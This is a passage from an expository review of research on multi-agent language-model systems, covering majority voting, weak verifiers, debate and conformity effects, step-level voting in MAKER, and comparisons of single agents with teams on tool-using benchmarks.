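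Yang and colleagues estimate K without knowing the right answers by measuring how similar the agents' written solutions are. On the science questions, identical voters had an estimated K of 1.20 and an accuracy of 81.3%, while fully varied voters had an estimated K of 1.52 and an accuracy of 87.5%. Personas alone raised the estimate more than different models did (1.35 against 1.25) but raised accuracy less (81.5% against 83.8%). Agents can evidently phrase their reasoning differently and still make the same mistakes.

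### Verifiers that let mistakes through

Higher coverage improves performance only if there is a way to pick out a correct attempt. A proof checker can do this because it accepts no invalid proofs. Programmers mostly rely on unit tests, which compare the code's outputs on sample inputs with the expected outputs. Incorrect programs sometimes pass these tests.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the ordinary tests of two programming benchmarks and ran them on much larger sets of hidden tests. Some of them failed. One program turned decimals into whole numbers, an error that had gone undetected because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models produced these false passes more often. For many of them, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on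 a single attempt. Those models could not match GPT-4o with any number of attempts, because more attempts do not change that share on any given problem.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts are worth making when wrong programs that pass the tests are penalized. They gave one point for a correct program, subtracted C points for a wrong one that passed, and gave zero if no program passed. Allowing another attempt then raises the average score only if more than C/(1 + C) of the passing programs it adds are correct, which is 80% when C is 4. Easy tasks yield a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard tasks, where more of the passing programs are wrong. At C = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when computation was free. For some models, the best limit was much higher when C was small.

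Tests can also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues checked 122 competitive programming problems and found 35 whose tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. Such errors waste attempts, but they do less harm than false passes, since another correct attempt may pass.

### Agreement as a substitute for a verifier

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement among agents can serve as a check on the many questions that have no test to run. They asked five open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters yes/no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, with each model answering every question 25 times. They also pooled the five models' answers, giving 125 votes per question. Neither majority voting nor four other rules, such as weighting votes by stated confidence, consistently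 beat a single answer. On the expert questions, the individual models scored between 10% and 28%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Voting made three of the five slightly worse and two slightly better.

They trace the failure to shared errors. When several models got the same MATH problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some of the overlap has nothing to do with knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed much more often than chance would predict, with a correlation of up to 0.35.

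The sample was small, with 35 expert questions and 100 of each other kind, so a real gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The yes/no format also matters because each question has only one wrong answer, so wrong votes cannot split, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider this format the most favourable case for voting. They also argue that pooling works in mathematics because verifiers remove wrong answers, but self-consistency gained 18 points on GSM8K without a verifier. A better explanation is that arithmetic mistakes lead to many different numbers, which leaves the right one as the most common answer even when most attempts fail.

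Other 2026 work fits this reading. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on reasoning problems, a majority vote among several separately trained models, with one vote each, can select answers better than a model trained to score each step of a solution. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), a plain majority vote across different models scored 52.2%, below the best single model's 55.6%, because equal votes let weaker models overrule a stronger one. A trained aggregator, which uses features such as how the answers cluster by meaning, reached 60.3%, partly because its training supplies information that a simple vote lacks.

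### Stronger models

The plateaus above come mostly from models that were weak by the standards of 2026. A model that reasons at length before answering may make fewer random slips for a vote to correct, and the few results on stronger models suggest this. On the factual yes/no questions of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, 25 votes raised GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 74% to 80%. The two largest models gained nothing, with GPT-oss-120B staying at 80% and Qwen3-235B at 70%. This would happen if each model were either almost always right or almost always wrong on a given question.

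Yang and colleagues tested two closed models on Formal Logic. With varied personas, GPT-4.1-mini fell from 55.6% with two voters to 52.4% with 16, while GPT-5-mini rose from 35.7% to 49.2%. The GPT-5-mini result is hard to interpret because, without personas, the model scored 0% with two voters and 6% with 16. Scores this low most likely come from a fault in how the model wrote its answers or how the harness read them, so the large gain from varied personas may come mostly from fixing that fault.

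Frontier models do differ in their judgements. Jordanova (2026) asked five of them to rate real claims from users of a fact-checking platform on a five-point scale from true to false. The models did not reach consensus on 63% of 997 claims, and on 23% the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. Voting can improve on a single model only if the models' answers differ, but such differences do not show that the majority is right. None of these experiments measures how a frontier reasoning model's performance changes with the number of votes.

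### Voting on every step of a long task

Voting can help much more when it happens during a task instead of at the end. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Language models working alone had reliably managed only five or six disks.

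The MAKER system gives each move to several new agents, which work independently. Each agent reads the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, then writes the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps asking agents until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It then gives the winning position to the agents for the next move.

If an agent is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

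1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of a perfect run is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. For agents that err on one move in 500, the formula gives:

| Required lead k | Expected wrong moves in the whole run |
|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 2,097 |
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.008 |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote cuts errors about 500-fold, so the required lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes (k = 3), which means at least three million calls, and the run finished without a wrong move. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors per move but would have cost more overall.

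The formula relies on errors being independent, and in the real run they were close enough to independent. In a trial of 10,000 moves, no move failed in both of two separate passes. In the full run, though, some moves had more repeated errors than chance would explain, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Long answers were a sign of confusion, and about one in ten was wrong.

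The method depends on cutting the task into very small pieces. If each agent made a long sequence of moves, two votes would match only if the whole sequences matched. At the same error rate of one in 500, the formulas give a cost about seven times as high with 1,000 moves per agent, and about 500 million times as high with 10,000. A short description must also contain everything the next agent needs, and each step must have one recognisable right answer that agents give more often than any other. The Towers of Hanoi meets these conditions, and the researchers supplied both the steps and the strategy. Designing a program is different because two good designs rarely match, and an early choice can turn out to be wrong only much later, after every vote on the steps in between has gone well.

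Voting also did not make the job faster, because the moves have to happen in order. The votes on one move can run at the same time, but a million agents still had to work one after another.

### What voting leaves out about divided work

In the experiments other than MAKER, every agent receives the whole question, so the agents don't have to divide the work, fit their parts together, or resolve conflicting changes. MAKER divides its task, but people made the division beforehand. A plateau at four or 100 voters is therefore not evidence that a team of 100 would be too large for a project with 100 separate parts, and a steep coverage curve is not evidence that the same agents could build something together.

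The results are more useful as an equal-budget baseline for teams whose agents discuss their answers.

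## Experiments with agents that debate or revise each other's answers

A vote counts only the agents' final answers, not their reasoning. If only one agent in five notices a trap in the question, the other four outvote it. In a debate, agents read one another's reasoning before they vote, so a single persuasive argument can change the result, whether it is right or wrong. This extra reading also makes a debate take far more computation than a vote.

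### One round of debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that most later studies follow. Several agents, all copies of the same model, first answer a question independently. Each agent then receives a prompt containing the other agents' answers and a request to update its own. The agents can repeat this exchange for several rounds, and a vote usually settles any remaining disagreement.

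In one of their examples, two agents must find the number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. In the first round, one agent guesses the number of rubies and answers 225, while the other correctly answers 595. In the second round, the first agent accepts its partner's figure of 140 rubies but miscalculates the number of emeralds and answers 560. It accepts 595 in the third round.

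Du and colleagues mainly tested three agents over two rounds, using a ChatGPT model. On arithmetic, debate scored 82%, compared with 69% for a vote among three agents and 67% for one agent. On school maths problems, the scores were 85%, 81% and 77%. That four-point lead over voting is about as large as the statistical error, and debate used at least twice as many model calls as the vote. Debate also beat a single agent on factual questions, but Du and colleagues report no voting score for those. They found further gains with more agents and with more rounds. In some debates, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers can't do.

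The agents tended to accept each other's answers, perhaps because of training on human feedback. Prompts that made agents hold on to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) compared several debate systems with methods that use less computation. They found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency, a plain vote among independent solutions. But the debate systems were unusually sensitive to their settings. Adjusting how readily agents agreed with one another improved results considerably, and could make a debate system outperform every other method tested.

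Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two components of debate by scoring teams of five agents before and after discussion. The table shows average accuracy across seven question sets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

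The vote won even though a debate with two rounds of revision can use about seven times as many tokens.

For Qwen, nearly all of the average gap between voting and debate comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. Across the other six sets, the two methods scored about the same, though debate led by up to three points on medicine, formal logic and common sense. For Llama, voting scored higher on five of the seven sets.

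#### Why discussion might not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an agent's belief as a weight on each possible answer. An agent with weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 0.6. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds 1 to the weight on that answer.

Suppose the peer is also right with probability 0.6. If the peer gives the right answer, the agent's belief in that answer rises to 4/6. If the peer gives a wrong one, the belief falls to 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as the starting belief. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. Individual agents may change their minds, but on average the group's belief in the right answer stays the same however long the debate lasts.

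Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate. Five agents that answer independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy doesn't change, the vote is right only 60% of the time.

The theorem depends on the assumption that agents count their peers' answers without judging the arguments. If a correct explanation is more persuasive than a mistaken one, beliefs drift towards the truth and the theorem no longer applies. Choi and colleagues improved debate by changing the procedure so that correct answers were more likely to be kept from one round to the next.

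### Debate, self-correction and noise

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested whether the drift exists and whether it comes from the other agents. Their title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling data, published in 1913, showed that output per person fell as groups grew. Their main experiments used teams of one to 30 Qwen2.5-7B agents on 724 hard multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), 1,017 arithmetic word problems (GSM-Hard) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). Every agent answered independently and then revised its answer twice, and the most common final answer became the team's answer.

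The three conditions differed only in the text that agents read before revising. In *debate*, each agent read all the other agents' answers to the same question. In *self-correction*, each agent read its own previous answer, presented as if a peer had written it. In *noise*, each agent read answers to unrelated questions.

Debaters get a second attempt, a longer prompt and their peers' ideas, so comparing debate with a single first answer mixes the effects of all three. The self-correction condition keeps the second attempt but removes the peers. The noise condition keeps the second attempt and the length and style of the peers' text, so any difference between noise and debate must come from what the peers wrote about the question.

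Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly measured how varied the final answers were. Their measure, effective team size, is 1 if all agents agree and 2 if they split evenly between two answers. They also fitted the constants c and β in their formula for correlation, where a β near zero means effective team size stops growing at 1/c.

| Test | Condition | c | β | Effective size of 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
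| MMLU-Hard | Debate | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
| MMLU-Hard | Self-correction | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.21 |
| MMLU-Hard | Noise | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.37 |
| GSM-Hard | Debate | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.79 |
| GSM-Hard | Self-correction | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.10 |
| GSM-Hard | Noise | 0.33 | 0.27 | 6.44 |
| GPQA Diamond | Debate | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.15 |
| GPQA Diamond | Self-correction | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.29 |
| GPQA Diamond | Noise | 0.53 | 0.00 | 1.76 |

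When agents debate, the fitted ceiling is about 1.2 effective agents on each of the two multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on the arithmetic test. The arithmetic results are the clearest evidence that conformity can cause a plateau, because thirty agents kept about six effective answers when they revised alone or read irrelevant text, but fewer than two when they read one another's answers.

On MMLU-Hard, conformity can't be the main cause, because the copies were so similar that they agreed almost completely before any exchange. Debate still left more questions on which all 30 agents gave the same wrong answer, an error no voting rule can correct. This happened on 30% of MMLU-Hard questions after debate, compared with 14% under noise, and on 48% of GPQA Diamond questions, compared with 11%.

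#### What happened to accuracy

Debate raised accuracy on GSM-Hard from 10% with one agent to 26% with 30. Self-correction raised it to 28%, so the gain did not depend on having peers. Both methods gained one to three points on the other two tests. Debate used about ten times as many prompt tokens as self-correction.

The prompts may partly explain the size of the GSM-Hard gain, because they required agents to write their final answer before their reasoning. Each agent therefore gave its first answer without any written reasoning to draw on, but could read that reasoning during self-correction. Agents that reason before they answer may gain less from a second attempt.

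The agents responded to good arguments, contrary to the assumption behind the martingale. In teams of ten, wrong agents facing a correct majority on GSM-Hard switched 79% of the time, while correct agents facing a wrong majority switched 24%. On MMLU-Hard the figures were 89% and 60%. Debate therefore improved individual answers on average. It failed to beat self-correction because agents revising alone also fixed mistakes, and their remaining errors stayed more varied than those of debating agents.

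#### Varied answers and varied correctness

A high effective size can be misleading when a question has many possible wrong answers, because ten agents can give ten different answers and all be wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the calculation using only whether each agent was right or wrong. On GSM-Hard, the ceilings became about 1.1 for debate and 1.4 for the other two conditions, and β was near zero in all three. Much of the apparent independence under self-correction came from agents giving different wrong numbers. Those differences still help a vote, but they don't mean that six agents are solving different problems correctly.

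#### More peers or more rounds

A harness designer might hope to preserve variety by letting each agent read only a few others. To see why this has a limited effect, suppose an agent holds a minority answer, and each peer with the leading answer has a probability a of converting it. The agent keeps its answer after reading k such peers with probability (1 − a)^k. After t rounds, the probability is

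(1 − a)^(kt)

For a given a, the probability that an agent keeps its answer depends only on kt, the number of peers it reads per round multiplied by the number of rounds. If each peer's answer has a 5% chance of making the agent change its own (a = 0.05), the agent keeps its answer with probability 0.95^12, or 54%, whether it reads four peers in each of three rounds or two peers in each of six.

Measurements supported the prediction when agents already largely agreed. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, those two schedules produced agreement scores between 0.66 and 0.69, where 1 is complete agreement. The rule was less reliable for a single round of exchange and for questions on which agents initially disagreed widely. Because the rule covers only agreement, two schedules with the same product may differ in accuracy.

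#### Mixed model families

Replacing the copies with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents lowered c on every test, for example from 0.85 to 0.54 on MMLU-Hard. The fitted ceilings rose to between 1.8 and 2.9, but β stayed at zero, so the plateau remained.

The measured gains were smaller than the fitted ones. With 30 agents, effective size rose from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.79 to 2.25 on GSM-Hard and from 1.15 to 1.27 on GPQA Diamond. Accuracy did not always rise with effective size. The mixed teams scored higher than the Qwen teams on GSM-Hard (32% against 26%) but lower on MMLU-Hard (45% against 58%). These accuracy comparisons are rough because the mixed teams answered smaller sets of questions, but they fit the earlier finding on voting that varied models help only if the added models are good enough.

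#### Stronger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with each other even more, with an effective size of 1.24 on GSM-Hard under debate. A version of Qwen3-8B that reasons at length before answering scored 87% alone on MMLU-Hard, and five debating copies had an effective size of 1.02. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect the same of frontier models, but they tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only as a single agent. It scored 97% on MMLU-Hard, which leaves a team almost no room to improve. The experiments did not test teams of frontier models on problems that their members usually get wrong. They also excluded tools, assigned roles and teams of more than 30 agents.

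### Revising in turn

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to eight copies of a model, which took turns speaking for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far. The first agent then wrote the team's answer, with no vote. With small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding agents only lowered accuracy. With larger models, the best team size depended on the task. Some results in the table come from a variant that padded every conversation to the same length, and others from AutoGen, a software framework that let agents debate in a group chat.

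| Model and arrangement | Task | Best team size | Accuracy at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, turns | Philosophy | 1 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, turns | Computer science | 1 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, group chat | Abstract algebra | 4 or 5 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, group chat | College physics | 5 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, turns | College physics | 2 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, padded turns | College physics | 3 to 6 | 73% |
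| Qwen2.5-72B, padded turns | Abstract algebra | 4 | 73% |

They describe the general pattern as an inverted U, in which accuracy rises to a peak and then falls. The evidence for a precise peak is thin because each subject had only 17 questions, each answered three times. In the padded algebra test, accuracy fell from 73% with four agents to 65% with eight, a difference of four answers out of 51. Some declines were much larger. On formal logic, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 59% with one agent to 25% with eight, no better than guessing among four options.

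The padding tested whether larger teams fail simply because their conversations are longer. Performance still rose and fell when the length was fixed, so length alone does not explain the failures. But filler text is easier to ignore than another agent's mistake, so the test does not show exactly what goes wrong.

One transcript suggests how working in a group can cause errors. Three agents had to find which of the numbers 0 to 4 make a certain polynomial divisible by five. They correctly accepted 0 and rejected 1. One agent then tested 2 in a different polynomial, and the others did not notice. No agent tested 3 or 4, and in the last round an agent summarised the results using the wrong polynomial. The team answered that only 0 works, but 4 also works. A single agent checking the five numbers in order would have had fewer chances to skip a number or switch polynomials.

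### Larger groups that split into camps

In the experiments described so far, every agent had the same question and the same information. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), from Harvard and NTT Research, gives each agent different evidence. The agents try to identify one of 28 national flags, and each sees only a small random crop of it. They talk in pairs, passing on a guess and a one-sentence reason, and each remembers the last eight messages it received.

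With GPT-4o agents, discussion raised the average share of agents that named the right country, which was highest in groups of 16 and lower in larger groups of up to 128. With four agents, between 26% and 34% of runs ended in agreement on a wrong country, depending on how strictly Pavlova and Tanaka defined agreement. No runs with 128 agents ended that way, but 57% to 60% ended with the group split between competing answers.

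In one game, the hidden flag was France's. A group of four had too little evidence to identify it, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru. A crop containing only red and white fits either flag, but one containing any blue rules out Peru.

Suppose each agent sees one crop, and one crop in ten settles the question correctly while one in fifty strongly suggests a wrong answer. A group of four has a 34% chance of including at least one agent with decisive evidence and an 8% chance of including a misled one. With 16 agents, the chances rise to 81% and 28%. With 128, both kinds of agent are almost certain to be present. Agents with firm evidence rarely change their answers, so both kinds keep persuading undecided agents and neither answer disappears.

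Small groups of agents can also agree by chance. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) describes how agents with no initial preference copy one another until they agree on one label, which Tanaka calls memetic drift. In larger groups, chance matters less, and weak biases that many agents share influence the outcome more.

The theory explains the split better than it explains the fall in accuracy. In its simplest version, average accuracy never falls as the group grows, and Pavlova and Tanaka got a peak, at 32 agents, only after adding the mix of helpful and misleading crops from their actual runs. The decline is also modest, with the share of runs ending in correct agreement falling from about half with 16 agents to about 40% with 128, a difference of about five runs out of nearly 40. Accuracy here means the share of agents that are right, so a 60–40 split in favour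 of France counts as 60%, even though a final vote would give the right answer. In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, NTT Research's own summary of the work, Shaw cautions that the figure of 16 is specific to this task, model and way of communicating.

### Where exchange helped

The flag game also provides some of the best evidence for discussion. An agent that sees only red and white cannot work out the answer by thinking longer, but another agent can tell it about the blue stripe. When eight agents could all see one another's guesses, the average share that ended with the right answer rose from 54% to 81% as the prompts told them to give those guesses more weight. In paired conversations, strong encouragement to trust others worked best. The strongest instruction to do so worked less well because agents then copied individual mistakes too readily.

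Mixed teams and capable managers also helped. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 identified single crops about equally well but made different kinds of errors, and the most accurate groups of eight contained both. In another version, a manager that saw no crop decided from the agents' reports. With the same kinds of agents reporting, GPT-5.4 managers were right 57% of the time and GPT-4o managers about 48%.

Some forms of debate also work better than others on ordinary questions. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that collaborative debate beat a single agent on most datasets and models, while adversarial debate, in which agents argue against each other, often did worse. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) attributes such failures to what each format rewards. Agents that compete to win produce misleading arguments, and agents told to reach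 consensus drop useful disagreements too early. In tests with pairs of different models, a format that encouraged informative and truthful messages detected errors better than earlier kinds of debate.

Larger models show some gains too. In results that Li, Gu and colleagues reprint from earlier work, Llama-3.1-70B scored 81% on the hardest level of the MATH word problems with one agent reasoning step by step, and 86% with debate. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, debate raised the number of problems solved from five to six. As in *M3MAD-Bench*, the comparison is with a single agent, so a vote with the same budget might have achieved the same gains.

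The evidence against debate comes from an equally narrow range of designs. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most use one design, in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer, remembers only recent messages and votes at the end. Researchers adopted this design largely by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives.

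## Teams compared with single agents on tasks that need tools

When a task needs tools, each action changes the situation in which the next one is taken, whereas in a voting experiment the question stays the same whatever the agents answer. For example, an agent repairing a program edits a file, runs the tests and uses the reported errors to choose its next edit. If the first edit breaks something, every later step starts from a broken program.

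Results are also harder to combine. An operator can take a vote over ten answers to a maths problem, but not over ten half-finished edits to the same program. In a team, each agent has the results of its own actions but gets information about the rest of the job through messages that leave out most of the detail, whereas a single agent has everything in one history.

Splitting a fixed budget among a team can also leave each agent with too little to finish its work. When each step depends on the one before it, ten agents with an hour each get no further than one agent with an hour.

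### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how much these problems matter. Their paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*), is the published version of their 2025 preprint. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, an orchestrator with workers, all-to-all exchange, and a hybrid of the last two. Most teams had three working agents, plus an orchestrator if the arrangement needed one.

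Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were run on four of the tests, and eight of them on the other two, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 by then. Each model was run in five arrangements on each test, which makes 260 configurations. The prompts and tools were the same throughout. The table gives average success rates from the preprint. "About" marks rates calculated from a percentage change.

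| Task and benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | 63.1%, orchestrator | about 55%, independent |
| Finding facts across web pages (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 34.7%, all-to-all | about 21%, independent |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | 66.4%, all-to-all | about 56%, independent |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
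| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, orchestrator |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

Kim and colleagues mostly report relative changes. On financial analysis, the orchestrated team's score was 80.8% higher than the single agent's, a gain of 28 percentage points. On the crafting game, the teams scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, because large gains and large losses nearly cancelled out.

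Judging by the logs, crafting probably went so badly because the team used up turns on coordination. One agent can craft the stone wall described earlier in three moves, but the team gave the recipe search, the inventory check and the crafting to three different agents. Although the game answers a recipe search immediately, the result had to pass through the orchestrator before crafting could start. The assignments and reports saved no time and left fewer turns for correcting a misplaced stone.

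The financial questions, by contrast, could be split into independent parts. When asked about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company filings, and spent five more turns checking sources one at a time without covering enough of them. In the team, three workers each took a different part of the question and could start without the others' results.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a task divides into parallel parts. Their conclusion fits the logs, but their complexity scores for the benchmarks, which run from 0 to 1, do little to support it. Financial analysis (0.41) and crafting (0.42) scored almost the same. They also based the scores partly on how much teams lost on each benchmark, so even a good fit between the scores and the teams' results would have been partly circular.

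### How equal the budgets were

The study is meant to compare arrangements on an equal budget, with each averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. Other figures in the preprint are hard to reconcile with this. Its appendix limits a single agent to ten passes through the loop, while three agents in an all-to-all exchange could make 27 in total (three passes per agent in each of three rounds) and three orchestrated workers could make 45. The teams also took many more turns in practice. In this table, overhead means extra turns as a percentage of the single agent's turns.

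| Arrangement | Average turns | Overhead | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | none | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| All-to-all | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Orchestrator | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The hybrid team used more tokens as well as more turns. The preprint reports that a single agent achieved five times as many successes per thousand tokens as the hybrid team. Since the two solved about the same share of tasks, the hybrid team must have used nearly five times as many tokens.

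If so, the crafting result is even worse for teams, since they performed worse with more resources. The financial result is also less impressive, because a lone agent that stopped after ten passes might have worked through the same sources if it had been allowed thirty or forty.

### The 45% threshold

According to Kim and colleagues, extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. A plausible reason is that a capable agent leaves few mistakes for its teammates to correct, while the overhead of exchanging messages stays the same.

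The figure comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 scores. Let A be the size of the team on a logarithmic scale and P the single agent's score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Two terms in the equation carry most of the argument:

0.040A − 0.236AP

A larger team raises the predicted score when 0.040 − 0.236P is positive, where P is the single-agent score measured in standard deviations above the average. This is true when P is below 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a single-agent score of about 45%.

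Kim and colleagues report that in 94% of cases on the software and command-line benchmarks, this rule correctly predicted whether teams would help. The preprint's results for individual models show the same pattern. Teams scored lower in 34 of 36 comparisons where the single agent solved at least 45% of the tasks. Where it solved fewer, teams scored higher in 23 of 36 comparisons and lower in seven.

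Each of those scores comes from 20 tasks, so a typical 95% confidence interval extends about 20 percentage points either way. Luck could produce some of the pattern, because a single agent that happens to do well is more likely to score above the threshold and is also harder to beat. But luck is unlikely to explain 34 losses out of 36.

The other benchmarks include clear exceptions to the threshold. On office tasks, the single agent averaged 63%, and all-to-all teams scored 3.5 points higher. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone and 79% with an orchestrator, one of the largest gains in the study. Teams can evidently still help above the threshold when a task divides well. In the published version, Kim and colleagues fairly describe the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

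#### How well the regression predicts

The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the 94% suggests. Results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, so 260 configurations on six benchmarks provide much less information than 260 unrelated experiments. In the preprint, the p-value for the term that combines team size with the single agent's score rises from 0.004 to 0.105 when the analysis accounts for this similarity. That is above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the effect could be due to chance.

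The preprint calls capability saturation its most robust finding, but bases this on a different term, the single agent's score alone. That term shows that every arrangement tends to do better on tasks where one agent does well, which would be true even if adding agents never did harm.

The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in scores held back from the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measures of overhead, messages and errors add very little. Kim and colleagues summarised an earlier version of the study in January 2026. It covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and its regression had an R² of 0.513.

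Kim and colleagues also report that the equation correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations from the same benchmarks, compared with 20% for a random choice. When they tried the equation on web search with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, but the hybrid was not best for any of them. Teams still helped these models, raising GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48% and Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 50%.

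### What error amplification measures

The January summary reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and that an orchestrator limited amplification to 4.4 times. It describes error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. The first figure cannot mean that independent teams got 17 times as many answers wrong, because the single agents failed 53% of their tasks and no team can fail more than 100%.

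The preprint defines the factor in two ways. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks overall and single agents failed 53.4%, so the teams' factor is 1.18. Kim and colleagues put the usual range at 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 is a trace-level factor, an estimate from the logs of how much extra work coordination failures cause.

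The amount of work affected by an error can grow much more than the number of failed tasks. In an invented example, a single agent misreads a company's revenue, writes 100 tokens of calculation based on the wrong number and gives a wrong answer. In a team, several agents use the same wrong number and write 1,700 tokens before the team gives a wrong answer. The team produces 17 times as much affected work, but each run fails one task, so the task-level factor is 1.

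The trace-level factor is also an odd measure for teams of independent agents, which have the highest value, 17.2. These agents don't coordinate, and the preprint's classification of errors records no coordination failures for them. The value presumably reflects mistakes that several agents made and nobody checked. The final step only joined the agents' outputs together, so a vote or a test might have removed many of those mistakes.

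The differences are smaller when measured by factual errors. Independent teams made 4.6% more errors than single agents, while the three arrangements in which agents could check one another's work made 22.7% fewer on average. Checking therefore helps to some extent, but the orchestrator may not be the main source of the benefit. In mixed teams on web search, strong workers under a weak orchestrator outperformed weak workers under a strong orchestrator in all three model families, though only by two to five points.

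### Changing only the number of agents

Most of the 260 configurations compare one agent with three or four, so they provide much more evidence about how agents are arranged than about how many there are. The regression's term for team size alone has a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the effect could be harmful or helpful.

In a smaller trial, Kim and colleagues ran two Gemini models in teams of one, three, five, seven and nine. The weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, all-to-all teams did best at a smaller size, and orchestrated teams gained little from having more than five agents. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the results are consistent with the idea that more capable agents benefit less from teammates.

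They also fitted a curve for the number of turns a team of n agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The curve predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. From this, the researchers conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four. The evidence for that limit is thin. The curve is based on averages for arrangements with one to four agents. Three agents took 11 turns when they worked independently and 26 when they all exchanged messages, so the curve mixes the effect of adding agents with the effect of having them communicate. A limit of three or four is also hard to reconcile with Gemini 2.0 Flash performing best with seven agents.

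### The same comparison with 2026 models

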